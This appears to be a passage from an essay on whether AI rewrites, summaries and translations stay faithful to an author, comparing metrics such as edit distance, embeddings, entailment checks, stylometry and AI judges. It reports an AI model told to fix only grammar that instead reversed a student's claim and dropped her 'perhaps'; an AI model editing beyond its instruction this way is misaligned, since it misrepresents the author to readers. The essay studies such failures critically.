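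Because of this caution, some dead authors will never get improvements they would have welcomed. But an editor can make a further change later if someone keeps the original, whereas readers who have learned a false version may never hear of the correction.

Silence from a living author is different because she can still object. A newsletter editor on a deadline can publish a shorter version that keeps her claims, the strength of those claims and her stance, then correct it if she complains. The editor shouldn't treat her silence as consent to a new conclusion.

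### Parody, criticism and accessible versions

Parody keeps the voice and changes the claims. "I was probably wrong to burn down the farm, my brother says so weekly, and I would do it again" works as a joke because it sounds like the farmer, but it would be a serious accusation if readers thought she had written it. The parodist doesn't need her permission, but readers need to know it is a parody. OpenAI takes a similar view of a user who wants invented government statistics for a satirical article, because the user doesn't expect them to be true. The article's readers also need to know that the statistics are invented, and Defoe's pamphlet shows that they may not.

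Critics don't need permission either, because otherwise authors could veto any unfavourable account of their work. A critic may write that the farmer's sentence reveals a lifelong quarrel with her brother. That interpretation may be a good one, but the critic should present it separately from what the farmer wrote. A model that summarizes a text to attack it should first state the author's position in terms the author would recognize.

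Accessible versions raise a harder conflict, because the reader may be unable to use the source. Someone with a learning disability may need short sentences and one idea at a time, which will destroy the voice of a novelist who writes difficult prose. The novelist can reasonably insist that the cover call it an adaptation, but her preference for difficult prose probably shouldn't stop a person from reading an easier account of the story, as long as the original remains available. The limits on changing the author's claims, their strength and her stance still apply, since disabled readers have as much interest as anyone else in knowing what she meant.

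The Commission's guidelines exempt AI from marking when it turns a disabled person's own input into speech or text, because it doesn't alter the meaning. In that case the disabled person is the author. A plain-language version that AI writes for a disabled reader would probably need a mark if it changed the source's style, structure and meaning.

### What each safeguard costs

**Asking the author** is the most reliable safeguard and the slowest. OpenAI tells its models to weigh the inconvenience of asking against the cost of a wrong assumption. If $p$ is the chance that a guess is wrong, $L$ the harm it would do and $c$ the cost of a question, then asking is worthwhile when

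$$p \times L > c.$$

If a question takes the farmer one minute to answer and a wrong guess would take an hour to fix, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of error is above one in sixty. A translator into Chinese must choose a word for either an older or a younger brother. Guessing which one the farmer's brother is will be wrong about half the time, so the translator should ask. A missing full stop is hardly ever deliberate, so an editor can add it without asking.

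The formula is less helpful when asking the author takes the requester's time but a wrong guess mostly harms the author. A requester who considers only their own losses will then ask too seldom. But an author who receives eighty questions about one chapter may stop reading them carefully. It is better to send a single list, limited to changes that affect a claim, its strength or the stance.

**Showing each change** lets the author decide whether to accept it, but takes up her attention. In the British experiment on political opinions, writers edited fewer than a quarter of the AI versions, so highlighting changes doesn't guarantee that authors will study them. Software could show the riskiest changes first, such as a missing "probably", an added "not" or a different number. For summaries and translations, which replace nearly all the wording, it could place each new sentence beside the passage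 it came from. This takes longer to check, and for a translation the author must be able to read both languages.

Labels are easy to add, but "edited with AI" is much less useful to readers than "Shortened by AI; the author has not seen this version". A vague label can also be unfair to a writer who used AI only to fix commas, if readers then doubt the whole text. Where a label appears also matters. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a required notice isn't clear if people can easily miss it or have to search through menus for it. The label in Google's original headline test appeared only after a click on "See more", so it would probably fall short of that standard.

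**Linking to the original** addresses whether the source is still available, one of the four questions from the film disputes. Linking is easy for a website, but it helps only people who click, can get past any paywall and can read the original's language. It can't help with a private letter. For a short passage, quotation is better than any of these safeguards. The farmer's sentence has 19 words, so her cousin could have copied it.

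## Measuring whether a rewrite is faithful

A list of what a rewrite must keep is only useful if somebody can check the rewrite against it. An author with one essay can read both versions, but a company that edits millions of texts or a researcher comparing several models needs a score. Most available scores measure something narrower than faithfulness.

In her essay on self-driving cars, the student wrote "since the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku was supposed to fix only the grammar, but it changed this to "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits", which reverses her claim. Any measure of faithfulness should flag that edit, but several would give it a high score.

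### Counting changed words

Edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. A program computes it step by step. If $d(i,j)$ is the cost of turning the first $i$ words of the source into the first $j$ words of the output, then

$$d(i,j)=\min\{\,d(i-1,j)+1,\;\; d(i,j-1)+1,\;\; d(i-1,j-1)+[s_i\neq y_j]\,\}.$$

The three options delete a word, insert a word, or pair up the two current words, which costs 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ. A related measure, Jaccard overlap, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number that appear in either. This is how three versions of the student's clause compare with the original:

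| Version | Meaning | Edit distance | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "since the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" (the model's edit) | Reversed | 3 | 0.50 |
| "since the cons do not outweigh the persistent perks" (two words swapped) | Reversed | 2 | 1.00 |
| "because the lasting downsides are at least as great as the advantages" | Kept | 11 | 0.06 |

Both measures rank the faithful version last. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, found the same pattern in a set of test sentences, where reversed instructions had an average overlap of about 0.72 with the original and faithful restatements about 0.06. This happens because changing a word or two can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewording it faithfully means replacing most of the words.

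Abdulhai and colleagues used a measure that compares how often each word occurs. With $P$ and $Q$ for the word frequencies of the two texts and $M$ for their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\text{JSD}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_w P(w)\log\frac{P(w)}{M(w)}+\tfrac12\sum_w Q(w)\log\frac{Q(w)}{M(w)}.$$

This measure is zero when two texts have identical word frequencies, so the version with "perks" and "cons" swapped gets a perfect score. It does detect when a model replaces a writer's vocabulary, so it is better evidence of whether a rewrite preserves the writer's voice than of whether it preserves their claims.

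Counting changed words is most useful for proofreading, where the wording is supposed to stay the same. The student's clause had no grammatical mistake, so an edit distance of 3 should have been a warning. For looser tasks, a large distance means little. *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?* (2026) compared two ways of having models correct machine translations. Their edit rates differed by up to 48 points, but scores on a metric meant to track meaning changed little. The researchers concluded that most of the edits were harmless rephrasing, though such a metric can also stay steady because it misses a change in meaning.

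### Comparing embeddings

Embeddings are vectors, and researchers usually compare two of them, $a$ and $b$, by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

A cosine of 1 means the vectors point the same way. Unlike word overlap, the cosine can be high for different words with similar meanings, such as "downsides" and "cons". But it also tends to be high for opposites, because they occur in the same sorts of sentences. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) notes that the usual definition of similarity in this field depends mainly on topic and leaves out negation. The student's clause and its reversal share a topic, a sentence structure and half their words, so their cosine is likely to be high.

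Frias tested a production system that used cosines to check whether a rewritten instruction still meant the same thing. It missed all 56 changes that broke the meaning. One turned "withhold the study drug" into "administer the study drug" and still scored 0.96, far above the cutoff of 0.60. The system did especially badly on weakened obligations, such as "must" becoming "should", a change similar to dropping a "perhaps". In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), two nearly identical sentences had a cosine of 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

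Some embedding models do better. When Frias compared reversals with paraphrases that shared equally many words with the original, the two best models ranked the paraphrase as more similar roughly 80 to 90% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The test sets were small and came from a single project. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that further training on examples of negation and hedging considerably improved an embedding model's results on negation tests. But a high cosine similarity from an ordinary model is still poor evidence that a rewrite kept a "not" or a "perhaps".

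### Why three studies seem to disagree

Abdulhai and colleagues infer from shifts in embeddings that models changed what students meant. Van Nuenen found that the average cosine similarity between a story and its rewrite ranged from 0.84 with Gemini to 0.90 with GPT-5.4, and concluded that the rewrites mainly changed style. Sourati and colleagues report that 87% of similarity scores were above 0.95. In its press release, Nature Asia takes this to mean that the models "largely maintained the original meaning".

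The first two studies disagree less than they seem to. Both used embedding models from the MiniLM family, but they measured against different baselines. Van Nuenen compared the rewrites with random pairs of stories, which had an average cosine similarity of 0.22. Abdulhai and colleagues compared the models' edits with the students' own revisions, which shifted the essays' embeddings only slightly. A rewrite can be much closer to its source than an unrelated story is and still be much further from it than the author's own second draft.

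Neither comparison separates meaning from style. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, explain why with a simplified case. Suppose each embedding $e$ consisted of one part $c$ for the thing a researcher wants to measure and another part $z$ for everything else, such as topic, style and length. The squared distance between two texts would then be

$$\lVert e_1-e_2\rVert^2=\lVert c_1-c_2\rVert^2+\lVert z_1-z_2\rVert^2.$$

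A large distance could come entirely from $z$. The models in the essay experiment removed pronouns and added adjectives, so some of the shift is probably due to style. Similarly, if $z$ is much larger than $c$, two texts on the same topic will have a high cosine even when their claims differ. Real embeddings are even harder to interpret because nobody can divide them neatly into these two parts.

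Van Nuenen also found that stories whose style changed more had slightly lower cosines, with a correlation of −0.26. He takes this as a small loss of meaning in the heavier rewrites, but it could equally mean that the cosine partly measures style.

Sourati and colleagues used OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, so their scores are on a different scale. In a forum thread called *Why cosine_similarity between embedding vectors is always above .68*, a user reports that a sentence about a recession and another about tulips scored 0.70 on this model. If unrelated texts typically score 0.70, then 0.95 is about five-sixths of the way from unrelated to identical. One pair of sentences can't establish where the scale begins, but *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) provides systematic evidence of the problem by comparing six other models' scores with human ratings of similarity from 0 to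 1. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.76 under one model and 0.19 under another. A rewrite that scored 0.95 on ada-002 therefore didn't necessarily keep more of the original than one that scored 0.85 on MiniLM.

Sourati and colleagues also had people rate some rewrites, but the raters were four of the paper's own authors, and they rated only 20 pairs of Reddit texts. The average was 2.97 out of 3. The top rating allowed "minor differences" in information, so a rater could reasonably have given it to a rewrite that dropped a "perhaps".

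| Finding | What it supports | What it can't establish |
|---|---|---|
| Abdulhai and colleagues: larger shifts than in students' own revisions, mostly in one direction | Models changed the essays more than the students did, and in similar ways | How much of the shift was a change in claims |
| Van Nuenen: average cosines of 0.84 to 0.90 | The rewrites stayed on the same subject and were far closer to their sources than unrelated stories | Whether each claim, reason and qualification survived |
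| Sourati and colleagues: 87% of scores above 0.95 | Most rewrites stayed close to their sources on this model's scale | That 95% of the meaning survived, or that no conclusion was reversed |

The passages themselves, such as the student's reversed comparison, are therefore the best evidence that meaning changed in the essay experiment. Somebody has to check the claims to find out how common such changes are.

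### Checking claim by claim

A claim-by-claim check splits both texts into short statements and tests each for entailment. If the source $s$ contains claims $a_1,\dots,a_n$ and the output $y$ contains claims $b_1,\dots,b_m$, the two scores are

$$\text{kept}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}[\,y \text{ entails } a_i\,],\qquad \text{supported}=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}[\,s \text{ entails } b_j\,].$$

The share kept falls when the output leaves something out, and the share supported falls when it adds something. The student's passage, which includes the sentence before the comparison, makes five claims:

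| Source claim | In the edited version? |
|---|---|
| Adding self-driving cars slowly would cause tension | Yes |
| The tension would linger | No; the transition itself now lasts |
| The perks don't outweigh the cons | No; reversed |
| The cons are persistent | No |
| Perhaps America isn't ready | Yes, but without "perhaps" |

The edited version makes six:

| Output claim | Does the source support it? |
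|---|---|
| Adding self-driving cars slowly would cause tension | Yes |
| The transition would last until production costs fall | No |
| The drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits | No |
| America isn't ready | Only with "perhaps" |
| It won't be ready until it can implement the cars efficiently | No |
| Efficient implementation would let people truly gain the advantages | No |

The result depends on whether the lost "perhaps" counts as an error:

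| Score | Ignoring "perhaps" | Counting "perhaps" |
|---|---|---|
| Source claims kept | 2 of 5 (40%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| Output claims supported | 2 of 6 (33%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |

The edited version keeps 22 of the 27 distinct words in the source passage, or 81%. Most of the shared words, such as "transition", "outweigh" and "ready", set up the sentences. The dropped words include "perks", "cons" and "perhaps".

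A strict entailment test would miss the lost "perhaps" in one direction. If America isn't ready, then perhaps it isn't ready, so the output entails the source's weaker claim. The source doesn't entail the output's stronger claim, so the loss lowers the share of output claims that the source supports. An edit that weakens a claim lowers the share of source claims that the output supports. A checker therefore needs to test both directions or, better, compare the strength of each claim separately.

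The student's claim that "the perks do not outweigh the cons" and the reversed claim that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" could both be true if the two sides were exactly equal. A very literal checker might therefore call the reversed claim unsupported rather than contradictory. A human reader knows the student wasn't describing a tie, because she gives the comparison as her reason for thinking America isn't ready.

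The scores also depend on how finely the text is split. If we ignore "perhaps" and don't count "linger" and "persistent" as separate claims, the source would have three claims and the edit would keep two, or 67%. The calculation also gives the reversed comparison the same weight as the loss of "persistent". It would be better to report any reversal separately, because no number of preserved details makes up for it.

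Automatic entailment checkers can fail on unfamiliar writing. In Frias's tests, one checker ranked a faithful rewrite above an unfaithful one 83% of the time on the first set of texts, but only 53% of the time, close to chance, on a separately written set. The second set had only 40 pairs, and the test compared whole texts rather than individual claims. A recent large model might do better, but a company should test its checker on texts from new writers before relying on it.

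### Asking both texts the same questions

Another method turns the source into questions, answers each from the source and then from the output alone, and compares the answers. With $A(q,t)$ for the answer to question $q$ from text $t$, the score for $K$ questions is

$$\text{QA}=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\text{match}\big(A(q_k,s),\,A(q_k,y)\big).$$

For the student's passage, the answer to "Is America ready for self-driving cars?" is "no" in both versions, or "perhaps not" and "no" if the answers include how strongly the claim is made. The answer to "Do the perks outweigh the cons?" is "no" in the source, but the edited version suggests that they may. Comparing the answers reveals this reversal without anyone having to split the text into claims.

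The result depends on the questions. If the only question were whether America is ready, the edit would get a perfect score. Questions written from the source also miss additions, so the checker has to write some from the output as well. For example, "What has to happen before America is ready?" can be answered from the edited version but not from the source. Ordinary factual questions wouldn't help much with Mark Antony's speech either, because a model that reads the speech literally could answer "yes" to whether Brutus was honourable from both the original and the tidied version.

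### Measuring voice

A standard measure in stylometry, the measurement of writing style, is Burrows' Delta, which starts with the most common words in a collection of texts. For each word $k$, it converts the frequency $f_k$ in a text to a standard score $z_k=(f_k-\mu_k)/\sigma_k$, where $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the average and standard deviation across the collection. The distance between two texts is the average difference over $n$ words:

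$$\Delta(s,y)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lvert z_k(s)-z_k(y)\rvert.$$

Specialists usually recommend texts of 2,500 to 5,000 words for Delta, but the stories in van Nuenen's study averaged 244 words. He therefore relied mainly on patterns of letters and used Delta as a check. Delta matched 15.7% of GPT-5.4's rewrites to their sources, 2.3% of Claude's, and 0.3% of Gemini's, the last being the same rate as guessing. Letter patterns gave similar results, so the loss of style is less likely to be an artifact of one method.

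A rewrite can score well on stylometry even if it changes the author's claims. The student's clause and its reversal contain the same function words in the same order ("since", "the", "do", "not", "the"). Stylometry can also miss changes that readers would notice. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found "notably" 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human writing, but none of its 14 stylometric features captured this. Van Nuenen says it is unclear which of the changes he measured readers can perceive. A test of voice therefore needs readers who know the author's other writing.

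### Human edits as a yardstick

Any of these distances is easier to interpret next to the change a person made to the same text. If $h$ is the human revision and $D$ is any measure of distance, the comparison is

$$R=\frac{D(s,y)}{D(s,h)}.$$

An $R$ of 1 means that the model changed the text as much as the person did. Abdulhai and colleagues found word-frequency divergences of about 0.2 to 0.3 for the students' own revisions and an average of 0.476 for Claude's general revisions, which makes $R$ roughly 1.6 to 2.4. Claude changed the essays' embeddings less than the other two models did. *MixDetect* (2026) also uses the same students' drafts as a control for AI editing.

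The ratio measures how much changed, not whether the changes were faithful. If a student changed her mind between drafts, $D(s,h)$ would be large, and a model that distorted her first draft would look restrained. Abdulhai and colleagues think a model should aim for the text the person would have produced with more time and effort. That seems right when a writer wants to save time, but less so when she asks for help because she couldn't have made the improvement herself.

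### How well do AI judges agree with people?

AI judges can take account of negation, tone and context all at once, which simpler measures can't. They agree with people best when the question is narrow. In *Edit Recommendation* (2026), a model judged whether two requests would lead to the same edit, and a person agreed with it on 93 of 100 pairs. About half of that agreement could have been luck, because the judge had called half the pairs a match. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

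$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.93-0.50}{1-0.50}=0.86.$$

The judge voted three times on each pair. On the four pairs where its votes were split, the person agreed with it only half the time, so a split vote may be a useful sign that a person should check the text.

Judges also need a reference text to compare the output with. In *RAVEL* (2026), a model's preferences between edited texts matched people's 90% of the time when it had detailed criteria and a reference text. Without the reference text, agreement fell to 64%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

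Preservation of nuance is harder to measure. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) compared several automatic ratings with people's ratings of how well a response preserved nuance. The best correlated at 0.67 with the human ratings but was off by an average of 1.75 points. The significance levels suggest that the correlations come from only about five data points, so even 0.67 is an unreliable estimate.

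Polish may also affect a judge's scores. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) tested 29 automatic measures of peer review quality on 674 human reviews and 4,044 rewrites that kept their content. The measures should have given each rewrite about the same score as its original, but changes in wording widely affected the scores. A company that uses such a judge to choose between edits could mistake the smoother edit for the more faithful one.

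People don't always agree with one another either. In *Teaching LLMs Human-Like Editing of Inappropriate Argumentation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three native English speakers rated 200 edits on four criteria, including similarity to the original. Their agreement was 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so an AI judge that disagrees with one of them isn't necessarily wrong. But when the nine fiction writers judged summaries of their own stories, they gave full marks far less often than Claude did, and the writers have better evidence of what they meant.

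### The author as judge

Only the author can say whether a "perhaps" in the original expressed considered doubt or was just a habit. She may also notice that a rewrite has lost a joke or a private reference that no other reader would catch. But her judgment after reading the rewrite is only indirect evidence of what she meant when she wrote the original.

An author may misremember what she meant, especially if months have passed. The rewrite may also persuade her. A student who reads that the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits could decide this is a fair point and approve it. Her approval is a good reason to publish the new version under her name, but it doesn't show that the model preserved her old position.

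Other authors may reject any change. Kundera first praised Heim's translation of *The Joke* and later condemned it, so a researcher who asked him both times would have recorded opposite scores for the same text. Researchers can test for a general dislike of editing by giving authors several unlabeled versions, including a light edit by a professional and an exact copy of the source. If an author finds fault with the exact copy, their judgments of the other versions are unreliable.

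What authors are asked also matters. Heavy AI users in Abdulhai and colleagues' trial were satisfied with essays that didn't sound like them, and writers in the British experiment on political opinions preferred the less accurate versions. A company that asks authors only whether they are happy with a rewrite therefore won't learn much about whether it says what they meant.

Finally, authors can overestimate what the source conveyed, so a fair test has to find out what readers understood from the original.

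### A test that combines the methods

These methods have different weaknesses, so a good test would use several of them:

1. Before anybody rewrites the text, the author lists its main claims, rates how sure she is of each from 0 to 100, rates her stance on the overall question, and names anything else that must survive, such as a joke or an ambiguity. The researchers lock this record.
2. Models and a professional editor then carry out the same instruction. The researchers run each model several times and keep an untouched copy of the source as a control.
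3. Each reader sees one version, without knowing who or what produced it. Readers choose the author's claims from a list that also contains false ones, such as the reversed comparison, and then rate her certainty and stance.
4. Other readers, who have read two or three of the author's earlier pieces, judge which version sounds most like her.
5. The author rates the unlabeled versions last, and the researchers compare her ratings with the record from the first step.

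The untouched copy separates the model's errors from the author's own lack of clarity. If $a$ is the author's recorded rating, $r_s$ the average rating from readers of the source and $r_y$ the average from readers of the rewrite, the error that the rewrite adds is

$$E=\lvert r_y-a\rvert-\lvert r_s-a\rvert.$$

Suppose the student had recorded that she was 60% sure America wasn't ready. Readers of her own passage might put her certainty at 65%, and readers of the edited version at 90%. The edit would then have added $30-5=25$ points of error. A negative result would mean that the edit made her position clearer.

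Researchers should report claims, stance and voice separately, because in a combined average an excellent imitation of the author's style could hide a reversed conclusion. They should also count the texts with at least one reversal, because a good average across other people's essays doesn't help an author whose conclusion the model reversed.

Studies have already used most of these parts:

| Part of the test | Who has used it |
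|---|---|
| Position recorded before the rewrite | Röttger and colleagues, with real writers; Liu and colleagues, with positions they assigned to a model |
| Readers who didn't know about the AI | Röttger and colleagues |
| Human edits of the same text | Abdulhai and colleagues, with students' own revisions |
| Separate check of claims | Peters and Chin-Yee, for overgeneralized conclusions only |
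| Separate score for stance | Röttger and colleagues; Liu and colleagues; Tsirtsis and colleagues |
| Separate score for voice | Van Nuenen, with software; Abdulhai and colleagues, by asking the writers |
| Authors judging the output | Subbiah and colleagues, for summaries of fiction |

None of them combines all the parts. Röttger and colleagues come closest, but they measured how readers viewed the writers and their opinions, not whether each claim was preserved. The most important missing part is a record of claims and their strength, made by real authors before a model edits the text.

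Cost is one likely reason. In the British experiment, AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a scale of 100. If individual readers' ratings have a standard deviation of 20 points, a researcher who wants an 80% chance of detecting such a difference at the usual significance level needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\times 20^2}{4.5^2}\approx 310$$

readers for each version. Researchers can spread those readers over many texts to measure a model's average effect, but that won't give a reliable stance score for any single essay. Reversed claims are much easier to detect, and a handful of careful readers may be enough.

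An author can do a small version of this test. Before pasting her essay into a chatbot, the student could write down that the perks don't outweigh the cons and that America is perhaps not ready. She could show a friend only the edited version and ask what the writer thinks. The friend would probably wonder why the writer believes the country isn't ready if she thinks the benefits are at least as great as the drawbacks.
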